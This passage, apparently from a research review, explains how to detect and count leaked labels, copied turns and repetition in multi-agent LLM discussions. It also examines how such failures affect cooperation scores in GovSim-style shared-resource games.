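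Outside simulations, a loop may not end on its own. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week attempt to provoke failures in agents that had lasting memories, email accounts and access to a chat server. In one case, the researchers asked two agents to relay each other's messages, and the exchange went on for more than a week. The agents had work to do, but no program was counting their messages. By contrast, GovSim's orchestrator stops a discussion at its message limit, even if the agents haven't finished.

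## How can these failures be detected and counted?

A program can search thousands of messages for leaked labels, copied turns and repetition, because all three appear in the text. It can't as easily detect whether a message adds anything to the discussion, which distinguishes agreement from copying.

### Leaked labels

Leaks are the easiest failures to count. For GovSim, the program searches every message in the transcript for "Response:", "Conversation conclusion by me:" and "Next speaker:", ignoring capitalization and asterisks. The leak rate is the fraction of all messages that contain a label.

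An exact search misses labels that the model has misspelled or translated. A researcher can add the translations to the search and allow a small edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one string into another. For example, "Conversation conclusions by me:" is one character away from the real label. A looser search also produces false matches, such as "In response: 8 tons is too low", so somebody should read the results.

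The program should search the model's raw output as well as the transcript. Each label should appear exactly once in the raw output, and any other count means the model broke the format. A researcher who keeps only the cleaned transcript can't tell which messages the parser repaired or dropped.

*MASLab* (2025) counted format errors separately from wrong answers in AgentVerse, a framework in which a model first recruits a team of agents. With Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors made up 22% to 57% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Without the separate count, these errors would have looked like bad reasoning. The percentages are approximate, since those for one benchmark add up to 102%.

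### Copied turns

A common measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in two messages, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores word order.

Two other measures take word order into account. One is the length of the longest passage that appears word for word in both messages, divided by the length of the later message. The other is the share of the later message's n-grams (sequences of $n$ consecutive words) that also appear in the earlier one.

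The exchange between John and Luke that Curvo and colleagues published shows how these measures can give different results. Both agents mention a limit of 10 tons and end with "What do you all think?", but Luke also explains his own catch and accepts the limit only if everyone else does.

Ignoring capitals and punctuation, John's message has 79 words, 62 of them distinct, and Luke's has 90, 65 of them distinct. The two messages share 27 distinct words, including "lake", "recover" and "healthy" but also "the" and "to". The Jaccard similarity is therefore $27/(62+65-27) = 0.27$.

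Suppose Luke had written only, "Thanks, John. Maybe we should agree on a sustainable limit for everyone, like 10 tons each. What do you all think?" Every word except John's name would come from John's message.

| Measure | Luke's real reply | The invented copy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Longest shared passage, as a share of the reply | 6% (5 of 90 words) | 67% (14 of 21 words) |
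| Three-word sequences that also appear in John's message | 5% (4 of 88) | 79% (15 of 19) |

Jaccard similarity barely separates the copy from the real reply because the copy is short and leaves out most of John's words. The other two measures separate them easily.

But no threshold on these measures can separate agreement from copying. Luke could have answered, "I agree. A sustainable limit for everyone, like 10 tons each, works for me." Nine of those 14 words (64%) form a single passage from John's message, almost as large a share as in the copy. Unlike the copy, though, this reply commits Luke to the limit. Five identical commitments to 8 tons would get the maximum score on every measure. Overlap scores are therefore best used to pick out messages for someone to read.

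Agents discussing the same topic share many words even when they don't copy each other. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026), groups of five agents, all running on DeepSeek-Chat, decided whether to look for supplies in a risky area. The Jaccard similarity between two agents' complete contributions averaged 0.28 when the agents had developed different personalities and 0.34 when they hadn't. The groups without different personalities talked for two rounds instead of three, so length may explain part of the difference. These figures are for whole contributions rather than single messages, but they suggest John and Luke's 0.27 is unremarkable.

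### Repetition within and across messages

For repetition inside a message, a simple measure is the share of distinct n-grams. Luke's "Let's keep the lake healthy for everyone", written four times, contains 27 two-word sequences, but only seven different ones, so the share is 26%. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes a score that adds up these shares for sequences of one to four words:

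$$\mathrm{NGD} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams}}.$$

The maximum is 4, which Luke's sentence reaches if he writes it once. Written four times, it scores 1.06.

The compression ratio makes use of ordinary file compression. A program such as gZip replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier appearance, so repetitive text shrinks more:

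$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{size of the text}}{\text{size of the compressed text}}.$$

Measuring repetition by how well the text compresses is fast and works on a whole discussion at once. It is less useful for a single short message, because every compressed file includes some fixed overhead.

Neither score shows who repeated whom. The self-repetition score measures repetition between messages. A message's score is $\ln(\sum_i N_i + 1)$, where $N_i$ is the number of other messages that contain its $i$-th four-word sequence. If five agents each send the sentence about the healthy lake once, its four four-word sequences all appear in four other messages, and each message scores $\ln 17 \approx 2.8$. If the sentence appears only in one message from Luke, that message scores 0 no matter how often he repeats the sentence within it, so this score complements the share of distinct n-grams.

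All these measures miss a sentence pattern repeated with different words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) replaces each word with its part of speech before compressing the text. "Kate proposes 8 tons" and "Jack wants 10 units" then become the same sequence of name, verb, number and noun. The method would detect the agents that all opened with "As the Bulgarian agent" or its equivalent, but it would also flag five fishermen who used the same polite sentence pattern to name five different limits.

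Text length can distort the scores badly, because longer texts have more chances to reuse words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports an n-gram diversity of 2.64 for full news articles by journalists, which averaged 452 words. The first three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04, and GPT-4's summaries of the articles, which averaged 55 words, scored 3.12. GPT-4's higher score therefore doesn't show that it is less repetitive than the journalists. The paper advises reporting length alongside any score. Cutting all texts to the same length also works, but it discards the later part of a discussion, where loops usually are.

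### Paraphrase

To detect a message that restates an earlier one in new words, a program can convert both into embeddings, $u$ and $v$, and calculate their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 minus the cosine distance that Kong and colleagues used, so similar messages score close to 1. However, because all messages in a fishery discussion are about fish, "I will take 8 tons" and "I will take 18 tons" may have very similar embeddings, although the second plan would ruin the lake if everyone followed it.

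A related score, BERTScore, uses embeddings of individual words to compare texts by meaning. It did poorly in the comparison of news texts, where its averages were between 0.67 and 0.70 for every source, human or machine. Researchers who use such a score should first check that it separates known paraphrases from ordinary messages on the same subject.

### High overlap between a designer and a programmer

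A high similarity score is easy to mistake for success because similarity can reflect either cooperation or copying. Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*. They paired a Designer agent, which suggested how to build a program, with a Programmer agent, which had to reply only with C code. The task was "Write a mathematical game of Fibonacci". They tested 12 pairings of open models and let each pair continue for up to 10,000 iterations.

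They compared each Programmer message with the Designer's previous message using two standard scores. BLEU measures how much of the Programmer's text matches the Designer's, and ROUGE measures how much of the Designer's text appears in the Programmer's. Both have a maximum of 1.

Some pairs stayed at a similarity of exactly 1.0 for long stretches because the Programmer was sending back the Designer's message word for word. The logs contained 9,730 iterations of repetition for Gemma 3 with DeepSeek-R1, 9,678 for Qwen3 with DeepSeek-R1, and 7,655 for DeepSeek-R1 with itself.

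Miroslaw Staron, who co-wrote the paper, summarized the results in the blog post *What are you talking about* (2026), where he calls high scores a red flag for this mirroring. He associates it especially with mismatched pairs, and writes that DeepSeek-R1 paired with itself put design discussion ahead of echoing. In the paper, however, the researchers describe that pair's echoing as strong, and its BLEU score was also flat at 1.0. It was still the only pair to reach a correct program and keep it.

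Basu and colleagues suggest that repetition may sometimes help to stabilize a solution. A simpler possibility is that the pair had the right answer from the first iteration and nothing left to do after that. In most later turns, both agents gave instructions for compiling and running the program, and only about 3% of the pair's turns contained code that compiled.

High scores that varied from turn to turn didn't indicate success either. The researchers interpret them as meaningful alignment in two pairs, Qwen3 with itself and Llama 3.2 with itself. All of the C code from these pairs compiled, but neither pair ever produced the game. With one task and two runs per pair, the study can't show how often echoing accompanies failure. It does show that researchers have to measure overlap, compilation and correctness separately.

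### Labels from a language model

Researchers can also have a language model label the messages, as Piatti and colleagues did with GPT-4-turbo. Their eight types of utterance fall into three groups:

- Information covers sharing facts, identifying problems and proposing solutions.
- Negotiation covers persuasion, seeking consensus and expressing disagreement.
- Relational talk covers excusing one's behavior and punishing others.

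In their analysis, 54% of utterances were negotiation, 45% were information and 1% were relational. (Their introduction puts negotiation at 62%.)

Broken and copied messages have no type of their own, so they can distort these shares. For example, a copied "What do you all think?" would probably count as negotiation. If 20 of the 54 negotiation messages in every hundred were copies, removing them would lower negotiation's share from 54% to about 43%. Nobody has published the number of copies, so the size of this error is unknown.

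The labels themselves are also uncertain. The 72% agreement between GPT-4-turbo and one of the GovSim authors comes from only 100 utterances, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 81%. Some of the agreement may also be luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two labelers would match half the time by chance, 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. If they would match an eighth of the time, it gives 0.68. For comparison, the two people who labeled conversation patterns in the Gothenburg study reached 0.71.

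#### MAST and step repetition

Cemri, Pan, Stoica and their team at Berkeley developed MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which many later studies use. It lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the finished task. The team based it on more than 1,600 traces, or execution logs, from seven frameworks. A language model can read a trace and mark which failures occur in it.

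*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which reused the MAST taxonomy, cites 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 for MAST's model labels compared with those of experts. At those values, about 74% agreement would occur by chance, presumably because most of the 14 failures are absent from most traces. For its own MAST labels, the paper reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main failure in each trace. Some crashed runs left nothing suitable to label, so counts of labeled failures can miss some of the worst ones.

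The MAST category closest to a conversational loop is step repetition, in which an agent repeats earlier steps without making progress. It fits Luke's repeated sentence, but it may not fit Jack's copy of Emma's proposal, because Jack hadn't made that proposal before.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and found step repetition to be the most common failure for every model. It lists the category at 15.7%, but for one model, Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition occurred in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. The 15.7% must therefore be a share of something other than traces, probably of all failures. The Gemini-3-Flash figures also show that repeated steps are not necessarily harmful, since an agent may have good reason to try something again.

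#### Checks on the labels

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested their labels more thoroughly in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates, then asked three people who had not yet seen the categories to describe what went wrong in each of 200 debates. The taxonomy's detailed categories covered 93.4% of the errors these people described. This check can reveal a missing category, whereas comparing two labelers who use the same list cannot. GovSim's annotator might have noticed the copied messages by first describing each message freely.

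The annotators then labeled the same debates using the taxonomy. The automatic labels matched the labels they agreed on with an F1 score of 0.84 for detailed categories and 0.91 for broad ones. F1 combines precision, the share of the program's labels that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the program finds.

Pitre and colleagues also had a model label 500 successful debates without access to their outcomes. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but agents stuck with a wrong framing of the problem in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. A researcher who examined only the failures might have blamed both kinds of error equally.

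The results also depend on which model is the judge. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same final answers, correct answers and definitions of failure, and their judgments about the detailed causes still differed. Judgments about something as simple as a leaked prompt label should vary less, but a pattern search takes less compute and gives the same result every time.

### A procedure for counting

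For a simulation like GovSim, a researcher could combine these methods as follows:

1. Save every raw output, the message that entered the transcript and the parser's decision about it.
2. Have two people label a few hundred turns as leaked, copied, repetitive or sound, without knowing how the run ended. For each turn that resembles an earlier one, they also note what, if anything, it adds. Report their kappa.
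3. Calculate the overlap and repetition scores for these turns, and for human group discussions of a similar task cut to the same length, as a baseline.
4. Compare messages from separate runs too. Agents in different runs can't copy each other, so any overlap there comes from the shared prompt or the model's habits.
5. Choose thresholds on half of the labeled turns, and report precision and recall on the other half.
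6. Apply the thresholds to all runs, and read the flagged messages before calling them failures.

The last step is necessary because copied turns may be rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 turns are copies, and the program finds 45 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. It then flags about 93 turns, fewer than half of which are copies.

The results should include both the share of turns that are copies and the share of runs that contain copies, since the same number of copies can be spread across runs differently. For example, two models might each produce ten runs of 120 turns, with 120 copied turns per model. The first model copies 12 turns in every run, while the second has nine runs without copies and one that consists entirely of copies. Both models copy 10% of their turns, but copying appears in 100% of the first model's runs and 10% of the second's. Excluding one run would eliminate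 the copying only from the second model's results.

Piatti and colleagues ran each simulation with five random seeds, which is too few to rule out an occasional collapse into repetition. Even if all five runs are clean, the true share of bad runs could be as high as 45%, because at that rate five clean runs in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

Rates per run also depend on how long the fishery survives. With ten messages a month and a leak in 1% of them, the chance of at least one leak is 70% over twelve months but only 10% over one. Leaks would then correlate with survival even if they had no effect on it. Comparing runs over the same months avoids this error.

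## How do these failures change cooperation scores in shared-resource games?

A bad message changes a cooperation score only if it changes how much an agent catches. In GovSim, each agent turns the discussion into notes and then uses those notes to choose its next catch, so the content of bad messages can matter more than their number.

### From a message to a catch

Suppose Kate proposes 15 tons each and the other four agents copy her message. The effect on the next harvest depends on what the agents write in their notes. Piatti and colleagues give two examples of these notes. In one, the agent writes that the community agreed on a limit of 10 tons per person, which gives it a number for its next harvest. In the other, the agent reminds itself to think about a conservation fund that Jack had proposed, but includes no number. A further prompt has the agent draw "high-level insights" from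 its notes, so a proposal may be reworded before the harvest.

Copying can make a number look better supported than it is. If only Kate had mentioned 15 tons, Luke might note that Kate proposed it. After five near-identical messages, he is more likely to note that everyone agreed on it, even though nobody checked it.

Other failures produce text that contains no number. If "Next speaker: Luke" ends up in a note, the agent learns nothing from it about how much to catch. If the whole discussion consists of "Let's keep the lake healthy for everyone", the agents have to choose their catches alone, much as if they had never talked.

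An agent can also ignore its notes and calculate a better catch, because its memories include the current stock and the harvest prompt has an instruction to think step by step.

The table shows what copying alone could do, assuming that the agents never recalculate and that they split the last fish evenly. In this scenario, all five catch 10 tons in the first month, copy the first proposal in the discussion that follows, and keep to it from then on.

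| Copied proposal | Stock at the start of months 2, 3 and 4 | Survival time | Over-usage | Catch per agent over the whole run |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 tons | 100, 100, 100 | 12 months | 0% | 120 tons |
| 15 tons | 100, 50, 0 | 3 months | 67% | 35 tons |
| 20 tons | 100, 0, 0 | 2 months | 50% | 30 tons |

When each agent takes 15 tons, the group leaves 25 tons in the lake in the second month. The stock doubles to 50 tons, and the agents empty the lake a month later. When each takes 20 tons, they empty it immediately. These two groups fail, while a third gets a perfect survival score, even though all three copy messages equally often.

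Over-usage even ranks the two failures in the wrong order. The 20-ton group destroys the lake sooner but gets the better score, because its harmless first month is half of its two-month run.

Smaller errors take longer to show. If every agent catches $x$ tons and the stock $S_t$ stays below the lake's capacity, the stock follows

$$S_{t+1} = 2(S_t - 5x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad S_{t+1} - 10x = 2\,(S_t - 10x).$$

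If each agent catches $x$ tons a month, the gap between the stock and $10x$ doubles every month until the fish run out. When each agent catches 11 tons, $10x$ is 110, so a full lake of 100 tons starts 10 tons short. The gap then grows to 20, 40 and 80 tons as the stock falls to 90, 70 and 30, and the agents empty the lake in the fifth month. For the first few months, the group looks nearly as cooperative as one whose agents catch 10 tons each.

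A proposal can also be too low without hurting the survival score. When Curvo and colleagues ran the fishery with GPT-4o, the agents lasted all twelve months with no over-usage, but each caught only about 71 tons of a possible 120. These agents may well have been careful rather than repetitive, but a group that kept copying a proposal of 6 tons each per month would get almost the same scores.

### A wrong limit that four agents endorsed

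In one discussion that Curvo and colleagues print, the agents spread an arithmetic error by repeating it. Luke runs on GPT-4o-mini and the other four agents on DeepSeek-V3. In the first month, Luke caught 20 tons of fish and the others caught 10 each. The remaining 40 tons doubled to 80. Kate then proposed that each agent catch 10 tons, saying this would leave 50 tons, which would double to 100. That would be correct for a full lake of 100 tons, but the lake held only 80, so the limit was 8 tons each.

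Emma supported the plan and called it sustainable. Jack repeated her message almost word for word, changing it only to credit Emma as well as Kate for the idea. John also endorsed the limit, partly in the same words. If all five had kept to the limit, the stock would have fallen from 80 to 60 to 20, and they would have emptied the lake in the fourth month.

In the next harvest, four agents each took the agreed 10 tons, but Emma took only 6. The published exchange doesn't include a reason, though an agent that worked from the actual stock would have had reason to take less. The lake's stock still fell from 80 tons to 68. All runs with this mix of models lasted twelve months, so the agents must have cut their catches further at some point.

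Kate made the original error in her calculation, and Jack's copied message added another endorsement of it. One discussion can't show whether Luke or John would have caught less fish if Jack had written something new or corrected the figure.

### Collapses before the first discussion

Many of the worst scores come from games that collapse in month one. Copied turns and leaked labels can't have caused those collapses, because the first harvest comes before any discussion.

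In Piatti and colleagues' fishery, eight of the 16 models emptied the lake in the first month of every run, including all three Llama 2 models, both Llama 3 models and Claude 3 Haiku. For each of the eight, the average catch was exactly 20 tons per agent, a fifth of the full lake. In Curvo and colleagues' version, six of 12 models never got past the first month, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B.

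Groups that last two months are less clear-cut, because they do hold a discussion between their two harvests. Both Llama 3 models lasted two months in Curvo and colleagues' runs. If a group takes 70 tons in the first month, the remaining 30 double to 60, and the agents can still save the lake by taking 6 tons each. A discussion full of copied messages could keep them from agreeing to do that. But they would have to cut their catches by more than half, and a weak model may fail to do so even after a sensible discussion.

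A formatting error in the harvest answer itself could still affect the first harvest. If a model wrote a range or a second number after "Answer:", the program might record the wrong catch. This would be a parsing error rather than a failed discussion, and a researcher could find it by comparing each raw answer with the recorded catch.

### What happens when agents can't talk?

To test the value of discussion, Piatti and colleagues ran the same simulation without it. They used only the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B. Besides the fishery, they ran two mathematically equivalent scenarios, one in which shepherds share a pasture and one in which factory owners pollute a river.

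The paper reports that agents without communication overuse the resource by 22% ($p < 0.001$), though its introduction says 21%. The figure is a difference in percentage points. Across the four models and three scenarios, over-usage averaged 23.6% with discussion and 45.0% without it, so removing discussion nearly doubled over-usage.

| Scenario | Over-usage with discussion | Over-usage without | Survival with discussion | Survival without |
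|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fishery | 12.0% | 26.9% | 10.1 months | 11.2 months |
| Pasture | 31.5% | 59.0% | 5.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Pollution | 27.3% | 49.2% | 4.9 months | 3.0 months |

Discussion had a much weaker effect on survival. Groups without discussion lasted about one month less on average, a difference that isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.109$), and in the fishery they lasted slightly longer. Discussion clearly changed how much individual agents took, but there is little evidence that it saved the resource.

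Over-usage can rise without lowering survival. In the fishery, GPT-4o's over-usage rose from 0.4% with discussion to 31.7% without it, but every group survived all twelve months in both conditions. Without discussion, some agents must have taken more than an equal share of the sustainable catch while others took less. Across all the runs, catches were also less equal without discussion ($p < 0.001$).

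Discussion, then, makes the agents' catches more similar. This would happen whether a group weighed several proposals and settled on 10 tons or copied "10 tons each" from the first speaker. The ablation can't distinguish the two cases, because it only compares the discussions the models produced with no discussion at all.

It also can't show how much better a discussion without failures would have been. If a fifth of the discussions had broken down and helped no more than silence, the 21-point benefit would have come from the other four-fifths, and working discussions would raise scores by about 27 points. But if copying a sensible number contributed to the benefit, removing the copies could lower the scores. Neither correction is possible without a count of the failures.

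#### A result that discussion can't explain

Claude 3 Opus destroyed the river in the first month of every pollution run with discussion. Without discussion, the river lasted 3.8 months on average. In both versions, the agents make their first production decision before exchanging any messages, so the difference must have arisen before any discussion.

The likely cause is the prompt. Agents read in GovSim's standard rules that they will be able to negotiate and persuade each other at the end of the month. To keep the rules accurate, the researchers would have needed to remove this announcement when they removed the discussion. If they did, the two groups of agents had different instructions from the start. An agent that expects to negotiate later may take more now. Chance is a less likely explanation, since greedy decoding removes most of the randomness from the agents' outputs.

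Small changes to a prompt can affect the first harvest. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the prompt described how the agents felt about each other. The agents split a sustainable catch equally in the first month when all the relations were friendly, but overfished before any discussion when some were hostile. A fair communication ablation would therefore announce the discussion in both versions and, in one of them, cancel it only after the first harvest.

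### Poor discussion or poor reasoning?

Piatti and colleagues suggest that most groups fail because the models don't work out the long-term effects of their actions. To test this, they gave each model four kinds of problem outside the simulation, with 150 versions of each, and compared its accuracy with its survival time in the simulation. Each $R^2$ value below is the share of the variation in survival time between models that a linear fit to test accuracy explains.

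| Task | $R^2$ with survival time |
|---|---:|
| Predict next month's stock if everyone catches the same amount | 0.69 |
| Choose a catch without talking to anyone | 0.92 |
| Calculate the sustainable limit, given that everyone catches the same amount | 0.76 |
| Calculate the limit without being given that assumption | 0.82 |

All four relationships are strong ($p < 0.001$), but the strongest, for the task of choosing a catch, is less informative than it looks because the task is nearly the same as the first move of GovSim. It uses the game's own harvest prompt, with a stock between 10 and 100 tons and no other memories. A model that takes too much in the test will usually take too much in the first month, which ends the game.

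Llama 3 70B could calculate the sustainable limit in the fishery problems but usually didn't apply it to its own catch. It calculated the limit correctly every time when told that everyone would catch the same amount, and 76% of the time when it had to assume this itself. When asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount just 4% of the time.

The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated number of tons. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody did that?" Llama 3 70B went from emptying the lake in the first month to surviving all twelve months in every fishery run. Across the models, the sentence added about four months of survival on average ($p < 0.001$). The researchers had not changed how the agents held discussions, so poor reasoning is a better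 explanation for these failures than faulty discussion.

The number in that sentence may help more than the moral idea. In their 2026 reproduction, Silverio et al. traced most of the improvement to the numerical instructions, and prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. If a number in an agent's memory is enough to change its catch, a number from a copied proposal may be enough too, even if no one gave a good reason for it.

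The correlations don't rule out bad discussions as a contributing cause. Stronger models usually reason better and also follow formats better. In García and colleagues' negotiation game, for example, the smallest models leaked far more often. Comparing models therefore can't separate the effects of reasoning from those of discussion quality. That would require changing the quality of the discussion while keeping the model the same.

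Comparing scenarios provides some evidence within a single model. GPT-4-turbo lasted all twelve months in the fishery but only two in the pasture, although the two are mathematically equivalent. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture is harder because the model must track both sheep and grass. This fits the reasoning explanation well but isn't conclusive, because the discussions also differed between the two scenarios and nobody compared their failure rates.

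### Newer models

These 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, sustained the resource in 53.3% of its runs across the three scenarios, and Piatti and colleagues concluded that only the most powerful models could sustain it. Later reproductions have weakened that conclusion.

*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the original pattern for the older models and then tested models trained to reason before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it. These did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computation. Older models needed explicit limits in their prompts, while newer ones coped better with implied limits. Silverio et al. also succeeded with a small reasoning model, so size alone no longer predicts which models succeed.

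Both results fit the idea that models in 2024 failed to cooperate mainly because they reasoned poorly about consequences. They are weaker evidence about the effect of discussion, because a model that reasons well before its first harvest may never need correction from others.

### Do the agents need to talk at all?

García and colleagues asked this question about a negotiation game over a sports complex. The main negotiator proposes the final deal, which needs approval from at least five of the six parties. The other agents vote automatically, according to whether the deal meets their minimum score, so their messages can affect the outcome only by changing what the main negotiator proposes.

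García and colleagues removed the other agents' messages and let the main negotiator work alone. In one version it reasoned once before proposing a deal, and in the other it revised its reasoning over six rounds. It still had the public description of the game, which names parties such as the Environmental League and describes the options, so it could guess what each party wanted. An earlier study also tried a game without conversation, but its agents passed a deal from one to the next, and each revised it in its own favor. García and colleagues removed that exchange too.

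They report that in many scenarios the single agent did about as well as the full negotiation. In those scenarios, the messages contributed little to the score, so copied or leaked messages probably couldn't have changed it much. Alternatively, useful and harmful messages may have cancelled each other out. The result may not apply to a fishery, where each agent controls its own catch and one agent's restraint is useless if the others ignore it.

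*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering the question for shared resources. It removed the discussion from GovSim and ran 50 games in each of the three scenarios, with five agents that all used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With a standard prompt that asks the agent to reason and then take the most useful action, average survival was 26.5%. This appears to be the share of the twelve months that a group survived, since the study's lowest score, 8.3%, equals one month. If so, the groups lasted about 3.2 months on average.

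With the researchers' own prompt, survival rose to 85.2%, or about 10.2 months, and reached 99% in the fishery. Under this prompt, each agent works out whether the group's roles already divide the resource and whether one agent's use takes it away from the others, then plans a division for the whole group and takes its own share. When the researchers also hid what the other agents had taken in earlier rounds, average survival was 81.5%, which wasn't a significant drop.

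Agents can therefore sustain a shared resource without exchanging messages. Being copies of one model helps them here, because they all arrive at the same division. But reasoning alike isn't enough to sustain the resource if the reasoning is bad. When Yuan and colleagues prompted each agent to predict what the others would do, average survival ranged from 16.4% to 46.5%, depending on the prompt. They explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

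Yuan and colleagues didn't run a version with discussion, so their results can't show how much talking would have added. Still, they suggest that a model with high survival in a GovSim run with discussion might have survived without it.

### Persuasion or a copied number?

Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups, which combined strong models with GPT-4o-mini, provide the most direct evidence that messages change catches. On its own, GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month.

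| Group | Average survival | Runs that lasted twelve months |
|---|---:|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 months | All |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 months | One in three |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 month | None |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 months | None |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 months | None |

When strong agents were in the majority, GPT-4o-mini overfished at first, then cut its catch after the discussion. Curvo and colleagues conclude that models can effectively influence each other's decisions. When GPT-4o-mini was in the majority, the lake usually collapsed before the strong agents could influence its decisions.

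The wording of the discussions makes persuasion plausible. For example, when Luke replies to John, he explains his 20 tons and promises to take 10 on a condition. He could not have copied either the explanation or the promise from John's message.

But Luke's next catch could have fallen to 10 tons for simpler reasons. The number 10 appears several times in the discussion. The mayor's report also lists what everyone caught, so Luke could have matched the other agents' catches without any argument from them. The fall in the stock might also have been enough to make GPT-4o-mini take less. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o-mini can't be used to check this last possibility, because they never reached a second harvest under the standard rules.

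Another of Curvo and colleagues' results suggests that a number may be enough to sustain cooperation. When they added the universalization sentence, groups of GPT-4o-mini agents with no stronger model among them survived all twelve months, and every agent caught exactly 120 tons, an average of 10 a month. The sentence gives a reason as well as a number, so the result doesn't fully separate persuasion from copying, but Silverio et al.'s findings suggest that the number matters more.

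The results with GPT-4-turbo suggest a different problem, which is that a perfect score among identical agents may not carry over to a mixed group. By themselves, GPT-4-turbo agents had a perfect score, with 120 tons each. With one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, no run lasted twelve months. If GPT-4o-mini had taken 20 tons in the first month and everyone had then stuck to 10, the lake would have lasted four months and the average catch would have been 36 tons. The actual averages were close to this, at 3.7 months and 32.3 tons. But Curvo and colleagues write that the strong agents reduced their catches when necessary, so a fixed habit of taking 10 may not be the whole explanation.

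Piatti and colleagues' experiment with a greedy newcomer leaves the same uncertainty. After four agents had fished together for three months, a fifth joined with instructions to make money and not care about the lake's future. In one discussion, the others objected to its catch of 40 tons, and it offered to consider a more balanced strategy. The researchers describe a run in which the newcomer learned to take less, but on average the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, so polite agreement often didn't protect the resource.

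A researcher could distinguish persuasion from copying by varying the strong agents' messages. Some would give only a number, some only a reason to protect the lake, and some a good argument with the wrong number. If Luke follows a well-argued but wrong limit of 15 tons as readily as the correct limit of 10, he is probably copying the number from the prompt without checking the argument.

### Testing the effect of bad messages directly

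None of the experiments above changes the number of copied or broken messages while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could do this by saving a GovSim run after the first harvest and continuing it with different versions of the discussion:

1. One agent proposes a number, and nobody else mentions it.
2. The other four copy the proposal.
3. The other four accept the number, each with a reason of its own.
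4. The proposal is followed by leaked labels.
5. All five repeat a slogan that contains no number.
6. There is no discussion.

The agents would then write their notes and choose their next catches as usual. Comparing those catches is better than comparing final survival times, because later discussions would add new differences between the runs. The notes would show where an effect disappears. For example, an agent might leave a copied proposal out of its notes, or record it and then ignore it.

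The test also needs a version with harmless extra text, because any addition to a prompt can affect the result. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* found that telling agents their relations were neutral produced different scores from not mentioning relations.

The proposed number has to vary too. As a simple model, suppose an agent's catch $r$ lies somewhere between the proposal $p$ and the sustainable share $s$:

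$$r = b\,p + (1-b)\,s.$$

If $b = 0$, the agent ignores the proposal, and if $b = 1$, it follows the proposal completely. With a full lake, $s$ is 10 tons. If the agents catch 13 tons on average after a proposal of 15, $b$ is 0.6. The difference in $b$ between one proposal and five copies of it would measure how much the copies add to the proposal's influence.

If agents only partly follow a bad proposal, the stock still collapses, but later. Since the sustainable share is a tenth of the stock, the gap between the stock and $10p$ grows by a factor of $1 + b$ each month instead of 2. If the proposal is 15 tons after a sustainable first month, the lake lasts four months when $b = 0.5$ and three when $b = 1$.

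If the proposal is 10 tons and the lake is full, $p$ and $s$ are the same, so the agents catch 10 tons whatever the value of $b$. This happens in the most successful GovSim runs, so you can't tell from their scores whether the agents calculated the limit or copied it. At a stock of 80 tons, $p$ and $s$ would differ. A researcher could therefore start with the discussion in which Jack repeated Emma's support for 10 tons, replace his message with a correction to 8 tons, leave everything else unchanged, and see how much Luke and John catch.

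## When agents agree at the end, did they deliberate?

Five fishermen who settle on 8 tons each may have worked out the limit together or copied it from one speaker, so their agreement alone doesn't show whether they deliberated.

A group deliberates if its members share facts the others don't have, test the reasons for each proposal, and can change their positions because of those facts and reasons. Deliberation in this sense doesn't have to end in agreement, since two agents can check each other's arithmetic and still disagree. Five agents who all accept the first number they receive have agreed without deliberating.

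A final vote and a consensus rate (the share of discussions that end in agreement) record only where the agents ended up. Suppose agents must choose between two limits, and each agent alone picks the right one 70% of the time. If five agents choose independently and take a majority vote, the group is right about 84% of the time, but all five agree in only 17% of votes. If four of them copy the first speaker instead, the group always agrees but is right only 70% of the time.

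### Facts that only one agent has

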